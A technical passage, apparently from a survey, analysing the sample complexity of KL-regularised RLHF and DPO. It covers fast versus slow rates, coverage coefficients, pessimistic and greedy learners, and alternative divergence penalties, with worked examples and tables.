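A learner with n noisy ratings cannot reliably detect differences much smaller than 1/√n, so the two columns correspond roughly to 100 and 10,000 ratings. Going from 100 to 10,000 ratings cuts the unavoidable loss by a factor of 100 at β = 1, 36 at β = 0.01 and about 11 at β = 0.001. The factor at β = 0.01 falls between the other two because the undetectable difference shrinks from ten times β to β.

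Within a column, the learner is equally uncertain in every row about which response is better. When Δ = 0.1 and β = 1, the two candidate optima give the first response 52.5% and 47.5% of the time, so a policy that splits evenly is close to both. At β = 0.01 the candidates are nearly deterministic and favour opposite responses, so an even split is far from both. The fast rate exists because a large β makes the target policy insensitive to small differences in reward, not because it helps the learner find out which response is better.

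### Earlier fast rates for multi-step problems

The fast rate is older than Zhao and colleagues' work on RLHF. Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023) obtained it in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* for Markov decision processes, in which actions affect the next state. They studied an agent that tries to make its path through an unknown environment as unpredictable as possible, then extended the method to agents that maximise a reward plus an entropy bonus. An entropy bonus is the same, up to a constant, as a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. Their algorithm first explores, then estimates the transition probabilities from fresh data and solves the regularised problem with those estimates. The number of episodes it needs is proportional to 1/(βε) times a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps, whereas the best possible rate without regularisation grows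 like 1/ε².

Tiapkin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the smoothness that regularisation introduces and to the explicit formula for the optimal policy. Zhao and colleagues' second-order argument relies on the same two properties. Tiapkin and colleagues believed theirs was the first fast rate due to regularisation, and they deserve credit for the first such rate for learners that have to explore. Liu's comparison of earlier rates also lists a 2023 article by Guanghui Lan with a 1/ε rate for learners that have a simulator.

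The polynomial in this first result is very large. For the version without rewards, the bound is of order H⁸S⁴A/ε, with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. The same paper gives a simpler algorithm whose bound has leading term H³SA/ε². The 1/ε bound is smaller only if ε is below about 1/(H⁵S³), which is 10⁻⁸ for ten states and ten steps.

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) followed later that year with a bound of order H⁵S²A/(βε). This is lower than the unregularised rate once ε is below about β/(H²S), or β/1000 in the same small case. The paper's reference policy imitates expert demonstrations, and the paper applies the method to RLHF by collecting comparisons between trajectories of that policy. Its final guarantee concerns reward alone, and the dependence on ε is again 1/ε². With N_E demonstrations, the reference policy comes within a divergence of order 1/N_E of the expert.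 A penalty weight β as large as ε · N_E then lowers the reward by only order ε, and substituting that weight into 1/(βε) gives 1/(ε² · N_E).

### The exact rate with a simulator

For learners that have a simulator, Liu found the best possible rate in 2026, up to logarithmic factors. The problem has K pairs of a state and an action, a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a discount on later rewards that makes about H steps count. The learner knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. It can ask the simulator for a random next state from any pair, as often as it likes. Liu analyses the plainest method: draw the same number of samples from every pair, estimate the transition probabilities by the observed frequencies, and solve the penalised problem as if the estimates were exact. This brings the regularised gap below ε from every starting state with about

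K · H³ / ( ε · max(ε, β) )

samples, plus a start-up cost of order KH. No algorithm can do with a smaller order, even one that chooses each query after seeing the answers to the earlier ones, as long as ε is at most of order min(H, H²/β).

Since 1/(ε · max(ε, β)) is the smaller of 1/ε² and 1/(βε), this is the two-regime rate for bandits with K · H³ in place of log N and the same crossover at ε ≈ β. When ε is above β, the sample size is the known optimum for unregularised problems, and when ε is below β, the penalty reduces the sample size by a factor of β/ε. The condition on ε is there because a very strong penalty leaves little to learn. When β is above H, Liu's upper and lower bounds do not match for ε between about H²/β and H³/β.

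The lower bound comes from the log cosh calculation. The learner chooses between two actions, each leading to a state that pays a reward of 1 per step until the process leaves it, after about H steps. The two states differ slightly in how likely the process is to stay. With n samples per state-action pair, the learner cannot detect a difference in total value smaller than about √(H³/n). Substituting this for Δ gives a loss of order H³/(βn) or √(H³/n), whichever is smaller.

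The upper bound is harder to prove. Earlier fast rates grew like H⁵, and summing the worst squared error over H steps gives H⁴. Liu reaches H³ by showing that the errors at successive states are linked, so the worst cases cannot all occur along one path. Like Zhao and colleagues, he has to choose a policy to average over; he uses the learner's own. If the errors range over no more than β, the gap at a state is at most 3/(4β) times their variance under that policy. In the two-response example with an error of 0.1, this bound is 0.0032, fairly close to the true gap of 0.0022.

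Liu's bound does not depend on the reference policy, because the simulator supplies equal data on every action, including those that π_ref almost never takes. RLHF developers have no such source of data, and they have to learn the reward rather than the transitions, which are trivial in the bandit model. Liu's theorem confirms that the two regimes persist over many steps, but developers cannot use it to work out how many labels to collect.

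Liu's simulations test the rates on the hard two-action problem. With H = 40, four values of β and between 100 and 30 million samples per pair, the average gap in the worst case fell like n^−0.53 in the slow regime and n^−1.01 in the fast one. It stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted minimum over the whole range. In the fast regime, the gap grew like H^3.02 as H went from 20 to 320. Zhao and colleagues also ran synthetic experiments, with five responses and a uniform reference policy. They found that the gap depended strongly on β but did not fit a rate, so Liu's runs are the better evidence for the two exponents. The rates also appeared with far fewer samples than his proof requires, since at H = 40 the theorem applies only from about ten million samples per pair, and most of the runs used fewer.

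On less contrived problems the loss can be far smaller. Liu derives the exact size of the gap for large n. At a choice between two actions, the gap is proportional to π*(1 − π*), where π* is the optimum's probability of the first action. This product is 0.25 when the two actions have equal values and 0.000045 when their values differ by 10β, so nearly all the loss comes from choices where the values are within a few β of each other. On randomly generated problems, the exact constant was several orders of magnitude below H³/β.

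## Coverage: what the reference policy's data can reveal

Data from the reference policy keep the average reward error small only over that policy's responses. A coverage coefficient measures how much larger the average squared error can be under another policy.

In the three-response example, the reference policy gives C once in a thousand responses. Estimating C's reward to within 0.1 takes about 100 ratings of C, which means about 100,000 ratings overall. Whether the learner needs that accuracy depends on how often the comparison policy gives C.

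### Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

The strictest coefficient, called global or all-policy coverage, is the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts, responses and policies. The older, linear bound relied on it. Some policy always gives the response that π_ref gives least often, so the coefficient is one over the smallest probability under π_ref. It is 1,000 in the example, but far larger for text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ responses of ten tokens, so at least one of them has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷ or less, which makes the coefficient at least about 10⁴⁷.

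In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) consider only policies whose average KL divergence from the reference is at most κ. In the example, a policy with a divergence of 0.5 can give C at most 12.8% of the time, so the coefficient for κ = 0.5 is 128.

But a small divergence does not guarantee a small ratio, because the divergence weights each log ratio by how often the policy gives the response. Suppose π_ref gives some response with probability 10⁻³⁰, and π gives it 1% of the time but otherwise copies π_ref. The divergence is only 0.63, but the ratio for that response is 10²⁸. Song and colleagues point out that the coefficient is always finite but can be exponentially large.

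Single-policy coverage is the largest ratio for a single comparison policy. It is 10.1 for a policy that always gives B and 1,000 for one that always gives C. This requirement is much weaker, but learners that rely on it usually have to lower their uncertain reward estimates first.

### Coverage through shared features

Probability ratios treat every response as a separate unknown. A reward model does not, because ratings of one response also change its predictions for similar ones. The coefficient D² takes this into account. For a response y to prompt x,

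D²(x, y) = sup ( g(x, y) − h(x, y) )² / E_ref[ (g − h)² ],

where the supremum runs over pairs g and h of candidate reward functions, and the average is over prompts and reference responses. D² is large if two candidates can nearly agree on the reference data and still disagree about y. In their 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues use the largest D² over all responses. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, average it over the responses of the regularised optimum, which gives a single-policy version.

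If every reward function is a candidate, g and h can differ only at the response y. With one prompt, D² then equals 1/π_ref(y), so features bring no benefit.

Now let the reward be linear, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), with known features φ and unknown weights θ. Write Σ = E_ref[ φφᵀ ]. Two candidates whose weights differ by a vector v have the ratio (v · φ)² / (vᵀΣv). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most

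φ(x, y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(x, y),

and it reaches that value when v is proportional to Σ⁻¹φ.

Suppose the learner knows that the reward is a + b·s, where s is 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C, but does not know a or b. The features are 1 and s, and the formula becomes 1 + (s − m)²/w, where m = 0.0505 and w = 0.0232 are the mean and variance of s under the reference policy. For C this gives 39.9 instead of 1,000, because the learner can estimate a and b from A and B even though it almost never sees C.

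| Policy | Largest ratio to π_ref | Average D², no shared features | Average D², reward a + b·s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Always B | 10.1 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| Regularised optimum, β = 0.2 | 66 | 72 | 8.3 |
| Regularised optimum, β = 0.1 | 586 | 589 | 27 |
| Reward maximiser (always C) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39.9 |

A reference policy chosen to keep D² small would do better still. Zhao and colleagues note that with d features, some reference policy keeps D² to at most order d for every response, however many responses there are. In this example, a policy that gives A half the time and C the other half has a D² of at most 2.

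Two constructions by Zhao and colleagues (2025) show that neither the largest ratio nor the average D² bounds the other up to a constant. In the first, the reference policy gives two responses almost half the time each and a third very rarely. The third response's features are the sum of the other two responses' features. At β = 0.1, the regularised optimum gives the third response half the time. Its ratio is about 11,000, but the average D² is about 3. The second construction has many good responses that share no features. With 100 of them, the average D² is about 100 times the largest ratio.

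### What changes when the data are comparisons

Zhao and colleagues adapt D² to comparisons by allowing the error at y to shift by an amount b(x) that depends only on the prompt. They also replace the mean squared error in the denominator with the variance of g − h across the reference policy's responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts. For a linear reward, these changes mean subtracting the reference policy's average features for the prompt from φ, both in Σ and at y.

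In the example, this removes the constant feature, and C's coefficient falls from 39.9 to 38.9. The difference of 1 came from learning a, which the learner does not need.

Centring can also make coverage far worse when the reference policy's responses are almost all alike, so that data adequate for learning from ratings is nearly useless for learning from comparisons. Suppose the reward is b times a response's length, and the reference policy gives responses of length 1 with probability 0.999 and of length 2 with probability 0.001. Ratings of the short responses reveal b, so the long response has a D² of 4. Almost all comparisons are between two short responses and reveal nothing about b, so the centred coefficient is 999.

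Features can even cover a response that is missing from the data. Song and colleagues give an example with feature vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), in which people compare only the first two responses. The second response lies midway between the other two, so the difference between the first two rewards determines the third. If the first two are equally common in the data, the third response's centred D² is 9, although the ratio of its probability to that in the data is infinite. A learner can therefore discover that the unseen response is the best. (The paper prints the weights of the reward as 10 and 1, which would make the unseen response the worst; the example works with 1 and 10.)

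In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, Song and colleagues trained policies with reward-based RLHF and DPO on 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. Both methods raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50. In a second simulation without the features, DPO still moved probability onto unseen responses, but with no information about which ones were good.

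### Why the regularised optimum always has some coverage

The regularised optimum has the ratio

π*_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

If rewards lie between 0 and R, the numerator is at most exp(R/β). The denominator is an average of exp(r/β) over reference responses, so it is at least 1. The ratio is therefore at most exp(R/β) for any reference policy. In the example at β = 0.2, this limit is e⁵, about 148, and the actual ratio is 66.

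The reward maximiser's ratio has no such limit. If the maximiser always gives one best response, its ratio there is 1/π_ref(best response), which grows as the reference policy gives that response less often. Suppose C's reference probability falls from 0.001 to 10⁻³⁰ and B's rises to make up the difference. The reward maximiser's ratio rises from 1,000 to 10³⁰, while the regularised optimum's is about 70, because the regularised optimum also almost stops giving C. Without shared features, the learner could not then estimate C's reward from any realistic dataset. This hardly affects the regularised gap if the learner's estimates stay between 0 and 1, but it can make the reward gap large.

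The two requirements get closer as β decreases. The optimum's ratio is 586 at β = 0.1 and 996 at β = 0.05, which is almost the same as the reward maximiser's.

### When a finite coefficient is too large to use

The limit exp(R/β) lets a theorem assume nothing about coverage and still give a finite bound. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, list a bound of this sort for greedy sampling, which uses the regularised optimum of the estimated reward without any correction for uncertainty. For rewards between 0 and 1, its sample complexity is of order exp(1/β)/(βε), times log N. With constants and log N left out, a target gap of 0.01 takes the following numbers of labels:

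| β | exp(1/β) | Labels for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1,500 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 74,000 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 22 million |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 970 billion |

The dependence on ε is the fast rate in every row. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the number is about fifteen times the 1.5 million open-source comparisons that Meta started with for Llama 2. At β = 0.05, the theorem still holds but gives no guarantee for any dataset that people could collect.

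Sometimes the exponential only reflects a loose analysis. In the three-response example at β = 0.05, the true ratio is 996, and exp(1/β) overstates it by a factor of nearly 500,000. In other problems, the exponential reflects a real difficulty. Suppose one response has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the reference policy gives the first with probability exp(−1/β). The regularised optimum then gives it about half the time. At β = 0.1, the reference policy gives it about once in 22,000 responses, so a learner with a few thousand labels will probably never see it. Unless the features let the learner infer its reward from other responses, no method can do well without more data.

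### What DPO and reward-based RLHF require

Song and colleagues use these definitions to separate DPO from RLHF with an explicit reward model. Their results concern the regularised gap. DPO's implicit reward is β · log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. They assume that this reward is accurate on average over reference responses, and ask what this implies for the penalised value J.

Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy gives only the first two. If DPO's implicit reward is too low by a small amount e on both of these, its policy gives each of them exp(−e/β) times as often as the regularised optimum does, and the remaining probability goes to the third response. With e = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the third response gets 9.5% of the probability. Because the reference policy never gives that response, the penalised value is minus infinity. Comparisons between the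 first two responses cannot reveal the error, because it is the same on both.

Song and colleagues conclude that DPO needs global coverage and prove that this is enough. For reward-based RLHF, coverage within a KL ball is enough. If the reward model's outputs lie between −R′ and R′, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R′/β, because its KL penalty cannot exceed the range of the estimated rewards. The regularised gap is then at most of order C times the reward model's root mean squared error on reference data, where C is the coverage coefficient for that ball.

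The separation depends on the reward model being bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that an unbounded reward estimate for the third response would make RLHF fail too, but they defend the assumption by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. DPO has no equivalent step. The counterexample shows that DPO could learn accurately on the data and still produce a policy this bad, but not that it would do so in practice.

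The infinite loss comes entirely from the KL penalty. On reward alone, the counterexample's policy falls short of the regularised optimum by at most 9.5% of the reward range, so the result is no evidence of a similar separation for the reward gap.

Coverage over the KL ball can also be nearly as demanding as global coverage. For rewards between 0 and 1, the same argument gives a radius of 1/β. At β = 0.2, a policy within that ball can give C in the three-response example about 80% of the time, which makes the coefficient 797, compared with 1,000 for global coverage. But no policy that RLHF could compute from a reward estimate between 0 and 1 has a ratio above 148.

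Song and colleagues obtain the slow rate, which requires C²/ε² labels. Zhao and colleagues later reduced this to C/(βε) under the same kind of coverage, which is smaller whenever ε is below βC. Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for plain RLHF, since a bounded divergence still allows very large probability ratios.

Their experiments support the claim that DPO drifts from the reference policy. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO with an added KL penalty on freshly sampled responses. Adding the penalty reduced the divergence from the reference from 69 to 49 and raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the comparison summaries from 44% to 51%. Standard RLHF with PPO still had a higher share, so drift may not be DPO's only weakness.

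### Other penalties need different coverage

The KL divergence is an f-divergence, meaning it has the form E_ref[ f(π/π_ref) ] for a convex function f. The usual penalty, called reverse KL, has f(t) = t · log t. Zhao and colleagues (2025) show that when f is strongly convex, meaning its second derivative is at least some α > 0 everywhere, order log N/(αβε) labels are enough for small ε. This bound contains no coverage coefficient, and the learner can use its plain reward estimate. The f for reverse KL is not strongly convex, because its second derivative, 1/t, shrinks towards zero as the ratio t grows. For reverse KL they prove a lower bound proportional to the single-policy ratio, so on some problems every algorithm needs more labels when coverage is poor.

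The second derivative of f controls how far the optimum moves when a reward estimate changes. Before renormalisation, an error u in the reward of y changes its probability by about u · π_ref / (β · f″(π/π_ref)). The regularised gap likewise weights squared errors in proportion to π_ref / f″(π/π_ref). For the chi-squared divergence, f(t) = (t − 1)²/2 and f″ = 1, so the weights are π_ref, and the data directly control the average squared error under π_ref. For reverse KL, the weights are π, so the bound on the error under π_ref must be multiplied by a coverage coefficient. For the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), f(t) = −log t and f″ = 1/t², so the weights are π²/π_ref.

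The optimum for each penalty in the three-response example at β = 0.2 shows the consequences:

| Penalty | Probabilities of A, B, C | Largest ratio | Expected reward | Coverage in the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.673, 0.321, 0.006 | 5.7 | 0.167 | None |
| Reverse KL | 0.399, 0.535, 0.066 | 66 | 0.333 | Average D² |
| Forward KL | 0.180, 0.040, 0.780 | 780 | 0.800 | Largest ratio times average D² |

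The chi-squared penalty removes the coverage condition by changing the target policy. For rewards between 0 and R, the ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy never exceeds 1 + R/β. The optimal policy therefore gives rare responses little probability, and the learner needs to know little about them. In this example, its reward is half that of the reverse KL optimum, although the same β does not penalise equally under both divergences.

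Zhao and colleagues checked the contrast in a simulation with 100 responses, 20 features and three reference policies. The gaps for the three policies remained different under reverse KL as the sample grew, but were almost equal under chi-squared once the sample was large.

Forward KL has the opposite problem. Its optimum is π_ref · β/(λ − r), where λ, set separately for each prompt, exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, this policy would still give C about 78% of the time if C's reference probability fell to 10⁻³⁰, so the ratio π/π_ref has no limit like exp(R/β). The penalty stays finite even for a policy that gives responses the reference never gives. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that π_ref gives every response positive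 probability.

They reach the fast rate under single-policy coverage, but the number of labels is proportional to the product of the largest ratio and the average D². In the example that product is about 610,000, compared with an average D² of 72 for reverse KL. Their lower bound matches the rate in ε, but it uses a uniform reference policy, so it does not establish whether the product is necessary.

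## Learning from a fixed dataset: pessimism and the regularised gap

If a learner with a fixed dataset overestimates the reward of a response it knows little about, its policy gives that response too often, and the learner cannot collect new ratings to correct the mistake. A pessimistic learner guards against this by lowering each reward estimate by its uncertainty, then choosing a policy as if the lowered estimates were true. A response then gains much probability only if its estimated reward is high and the data support the estimate.

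### Pessimism at the slow rate

Xiong and colleagues applied pessimism to the penalised objective in 2023. They assume that the reward is a linear function of d known features and fit its weights to comparisons by maximum likelihood. They then subtract an uncertainty term from the fitted reward and take the regularised optimum for the result. Bringing the regularised gap below ε takes about d/ε² labels, provided that the data cover the regularised optimum, and no other policy needs to be covered.

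To see why one policy is enough, write u = r̂ − r for the error in the learner's final estimate, as in the older, linear bound. That argument gives

J(π*_β) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π̂[u] − E_π*[u].

The first term on the right is the awkward one, because the learned policy π̂ favours whatever the learner has overestimated. If the lowered estimate is nowhere above the true reward, u is never positive and the first term can only help. Dropping it leaves

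J(π*_β) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*[ r − r̂ ],

which depends only on errors in the responses that the regularised optimum gives.

This bound is still proportional to the error, so it gives the slow rate. In their 2025 paper on offline learning, Zhao and colleagues show that a tighter calculation would not give a faster one. Xiong and colleagues' bound measures the uncertainty that remains about the optimum's average features, relative to a fixed baseline. Each example adds a limited amount of information about the features, so n examples cannot reduce this uncertainty faster than 1/√n. The KL terms cancel during the derivation, so the proof never uses the curvature that makes the regularised gap quadratic in the error.

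### The KL-PCB algorithm

Zhao and colleagues kept the pessimism and changed the proof. Their algorithm, KL-PCB, works as follows for ratings:

1. Fit a reward function r̄ to the ratings by least squares.
2. Subtract an uncertainty term Γ(x, y) = c · D(x, y) to get r̂ = r̄ − Γ.
3. Output the policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/β).

Here D² is the coverage coefficient, and c² bounds the mean squared error of r̄ over reference responses and is of order log(N/δ)/n for N candidate functions. By the definition of D², the squared error at any response is at most D² times that mean, and hence at most Γ². So with probability at least 1 − δ, r̂ lies between r − 2Γ and r for all responses simultaneously.

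The deduction is simpler when the learner treats each response separately. In the version that Ji and colleagues analysed in May 2026, r̄ is a response's average rating, and the deduction after m ratings is √(4 · log(2SA/δ)/m), where S is the number of prompts and A the number of responses. In the three-response example with 10,000 ratings and δ = 0.05, the reference policy supplies about 9,000 ratings of response A, 990 of B and 10 of C. The deductions are then 0.05, 0.14 and 1.38, and the deduction for C is larger than the whole reward range.

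Suppose the averages for A and B are exactly right, and each rating has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of C's ten ratings then has a standard error of 0.32, so it could plausibly be 0.63 too low or too high. At β = 0.2 the regularised gaps are as follows:

| C's average rating (true reward 1) | Gap without a deduction | Gap with pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.011 | 0.019 |
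| 1.00 | 0 | 0.019 |
| 1.63 | 0.213 | 0.017 |

Pessimism adds a small loss when the estimates are right or too low, but it avoids a loss of 0.213 when C has been rated too high by chance. Most of pessimism's own loss, 0.014, comes from almost never giving C. Capping the estimate at 1, the top of the reward scale, would also prevent the large loss here, but only because C is the best response. A cap does not protect the learner from a poor response that has been rated too high by chance.

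### How pessimism moves the squared error

The quadratic bound averages the squared error under π_f, the optimal policy for some reward f = (1 − γ) · r + γ · r̂ between the true reward r and the estimate r̂. Because f is unknown, the earlier fast-rate method needed data that cover every response.

Zhao and colleagues instead ask how the average squared error changes along the path from r to r̂. Call it G(γ). Its derivative is

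G′(γ) = (1/β) · E_x[ E(u³) − E(u²) · E(u) ],

where the inner averages are over responses from π_f. The bracketed difference is the covariance between u and u². If u is never positive, u² is largest where u is lowest, so the covariance cannot be positive. G therefore never rises as γ goes from 0 to 1, and its largest value is at γ = 0, where π_f is the regularised optimum itself. This gives

J(π*_β) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · E_x E_π*[ u² ].

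The reason is that moving from the true reward to a pessimistic one takes probability away from the responses with the largest errors. Moving to an optimistic estimate adds probability to them. The earlier case in which the learner has A and B right but misjudges C by 0.5, at β = 0.2, shows the difference:

| Final estimate of C's reward | Mean squared error under the optimum | Mean squared error under the learned policy | Bound from the optimum | True gap |
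|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0165 | 0.0014 | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| 1.5 | 0.0165 | 0.115 | 0.082 | 0.121 |

The two errors are indistinguishable when measured under the regularised optimum. The new bound holds comfortably for the underestimate but fails for the overestimate, where the true gap is 1.5 times the bound. The fast rate under single-policy coverage therefore depends on the sign of the error as well as its size.

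The rest of the proof is short. Because u is between −2Γ and 0, the gap is at most (4c²/β) times the average of D² under the regularised optimum. Bringing it below a small ε takes a number of labels of order

D²_* · log N / (βε),

where D²_* is that average. The earlier method had the largest D² over all responses in its place.

### A lower bound and what separates the two

Zhao and colleagues' lower bound measures coverage by C, the largest ratio of the regularised optimum's probabilities to the reference policy's. For any β below 0.36, any limit C between 2 and exp(1/(4β)), and any algorithm, some problem within that limit requires at least order

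C · log N · min( 1/(βε), 1/ε² )

labels once ε is small enough.

The hard problem has S equally likely prompts with two responses each. For each prompt, the reference policy gives the rare response with probability 1/C. The rare response's reward is slightly above or slightly below 1/2, independently for each prompt. The other response has a lower reward, chosen so that the regularised optimum gives the two about equally often. The optimum thus depends on the rare response, but only one label in C is for that response. To learn whether its reward is above or below 1/2, the learner needs C times as many labels as it would if every label were for the rare response.

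At β = 0.1, the theorem's condition on C allows coverage ratios only up to about 12, whereas the ratio can reach 22,000. The theorem's lower bound still holds for larger ratios, but it is no higher than at 12.

The upper and lower bounds depend on β and ε in the same way, but the upper bound uses the coverage coefficient D²_* and the lower bound uses C. In the hard problem with S prompts, D²_* is about SC/2 and log N is proportional to S, so the upper bound is of order S²C/(βε) and the lower bound is of order SC/(βε). With 1,000 prompts, the upper bound is several hundred times larger. S enters the upper bound through D²_* because each prompt receives only a share of the data, and again through log N because the uncertainty term has to hold for every candidate function at once.

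In simulations on the hard two-response problems, KL-PCB's gap fell roughly in proportion to 1/n and was larger when coverage was worse. Zhao and colleagues also ran a test on MNIST, where the prompt was an image of a handwritten digit and the possible responses were the ten digits. One reference policy was uniform and the other gave the digit 0 more than half the time. The gaps under the two policies differed considerably with small datasets, but the difference vanished as the dataset grew. This is only weak evidence about coverage, because the probability of each of the other nine digits differed by a factor of two, 0.1 under the uniform policy and 0.05 under the other.

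### Matching bounds for finite problems

Ji and colleagues removed the double counting for problems with S prompts and A responses in which a rating of one response carries no information about any other. Their deduction depends only on how many ratings a response has, so log N disappears. Each of the S·A pairs of a prompt and a response then adds at most order C/(βn) to the regularised gap, up to logarithms. Together they make

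S·A·C/(βn) when β is above about √(S·A·C/n),

and when β is below that threshold, the linear bound gives

√(S·A·C/n).

KL-PCB achieves both, and the learner does not need to know which regime it is in. Ji and colleagues prove lower bounds that match in each regime up to logarithmic factors, again with C limited to an exponential in 1/β.

For example, with 100 prompts, 10 responses to each, C = 10 and β = 0.1, the product S·A·C is 10,000. The regimes then meet at n = S·A·C/β², which is one million labels.

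| Labels | S·A·C/(βn) | √(S·A·C/n) | Order of the best possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 million | 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.01 |
| 100 million | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

At the threshold the gap equals β, which matches the crossover at ε ≈ β in the earlier bounds. Someone with one million labels could lower β below 0.1 without changing the order of the gap, since the second formula doesn't contain β.

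The table shows how the gap scales but does not predict its size. In the fast regime, Ji and colleagues' proof includes a factor of 128 · log²(2SA/δ), about 14,000 in this case at δ = 0.05. With its stated constants, their lower bound for the slow regime applies to no sample size unless β is below about 1/(186 · log A), or 0.0023 for ten responses. Such constants usually reflect the proof technique more than the problem, but they mean that the theorems establish rates and not how much data is needed.

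Proving that the factor A is unavoidable in the slow regime required a new kind of hard problem. The usual construction has a single best response that the learner cannot identify. Under a uniform reference policy and a very weak penalty, the regularised optimum nearly always gives that response, so C is about A. The unavoidable loss of about √(A/n) is then also about √(C/n), so the construction cannot be used to show a separate factor A.

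Ji and colleagues use many equally good responses instead. Suppose K of the A responses are worse than the rest by about √(A/n), too little to detect from the n/A ratings each receives. A learner then picks a worse one with probability about K/A and loses about K/√(An). As β shrinks, the regularised optimum spreads over all the best responses in proportion to π_ref, and C approaches A/(A − K). If two-thirds of the responses are worse, this limit is only 3, but the loss is still of order √(A/n). A large number of unrelated responses can therefore be hard to learn about even when coverage of the optimum is good.

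A bound proportional to A, the number of possible responses, is useless for text because that number is extremely large. Ji and colleagues leave reward functions with shared features as an open problem, so Zhao and colleagues' looser bound remains the relevant one.

### Learning without pessimism

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* reaches the fast rate offline by greedy sampling, with no deduction at all.

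The argument relies on rewards and estimates that lie between 0 and 1. The limit of exp(1/β) on the regularised optimum's ratio to the reference policy then holds for every policy of the form π_ref · exp(f/β) with f in that range, including the unknown policy π_f in the quadratic bound. The average squared error under π_f is therefore at most exp(1/β) times the average under π_ref, whatever the sign of the error, and the data keep the latter to order log N/n. The regularised gap is then at most of order

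exp(1/β) · log N / (βn),

which matches the sample complexity given earlier.

This does not contradict the case for pessimism. Both results are upper bounds, and they differ only in the coefficient that multiplies log N/(βn). Pessimism has D²_*, which depends on the problem, and greedy sampling has exp(1/β), which is a limit for all problems. In the three-response example without shared features, the coefficients compare as follows:

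| β | Greedy sampling: exp(1/β) | Pessimism: D²_* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 72 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 589 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 996 |

At β = 0.5, the greedy bound is slightly better. The penalty keeps every candidate policy so close to the reference that overestimating a rare response does little harm. At β = 0.1, the greedy bound requires 37 times as many labels.

A simple case shows that the exponential can reflect a real loss from greedy sampling. Suppose there are two responses, A and D, both with reward 0. The reference policy gives D with probability exp(−10), about once in 22,000 responses. The regularised optimum is the reference policy, so its coverage is perfect (C = 1). After 1,000 ratings, the learner has a 96% chance of never having seen D. A least-squares fit can then put D's reward anywhere from 0 to 1. If it puts the reward at 1 and β is 0.1, the greedy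 policy gives D half the time and has a regularised gap of 0.43. A pessimistic learner almost never gives D and has a gap close to zero. At β = 0.2, the same error would give the greedy policy a gap of only 0.005.

A greedy learner would also do well in this case if its fit assigned 0 to unseen responses, but that default is itself a simple form of pessimism.

The greedy bound is therefore informative when β is large compared with the reward range. A developer can compute it in advance, since it depends only on β, the reward range and the size of the reward class. The developer cannot compute the pessimistic bound in advance, because D²_* depends on the unknown true reward. That bound still guarantees that the method will do well if the data cover the optimum, and the learner does not have to check that they do. When β is 0.1 or less, realistic datasets can meet the requirements of only the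 pessimistic bound.

Greedy sampling is also much easier to implement. Computing D exactly requires searching pairs of reward functions for the largest disagreement, which is impractical for a neural network. Zhao and colleagues point to heuristics that approximate D, and Xiong and colleagues describe how to add pessimism to PPO and DPO, but the theorems assume a valid uncertainty term. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* reports simulations in which greedy sampling performed about as well as more elaborate methods. These simulations are useful evidence about typical cases, but weak evidence about the rare overestimates that pessimism is meant to prevent.

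### What changes with comparisons

For comparisons, Zhao and colleagues replace least squares with maximum likelihood, use the version of D² that ignores the level of the reward, and keep the other steps the same. The lowered estimate now has to be below only the true reward plus some amount that depends only on the prompt, because such a shift does not change the policy. The covariance argument still holds, and the number of labels is again proportional to D²_*/(βε).

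Their theorem states the smaller of D²_* and C as the coefficient, but the proof establishes the bound only for D²_*. The version with C does not follow directly. A small ratio C would help if the error were small on reference data, but the error of the lowered estimate includes the deduction, which can be large there. For small ε, they also prove a lower bound of order C · log N/(βε) for comparisons.

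Neither bound shows a factor for the range of the rewards, because Zhao and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1. Xiong and colleagues make the dependence explicit through the constant

γ_B = 1/(2 + e^(−B) + e^B),

where B limits the size of the reward weights. This is the slope of the logistic function at a reward difference of B, and the smaller it is, the less precisely choices determine rewards. At B = 1, γ_B is 0.197, so an error of 0.01 in a choice probability corresponds to an error of about 0.05 in reward. At B = 5, γ_B is 0.0066 and the same error corresponds to about 1.5. The number of labels therefore grows exponentially with B, like e^B or e^(2B) depending on how the proof converts probabilities into rewards.

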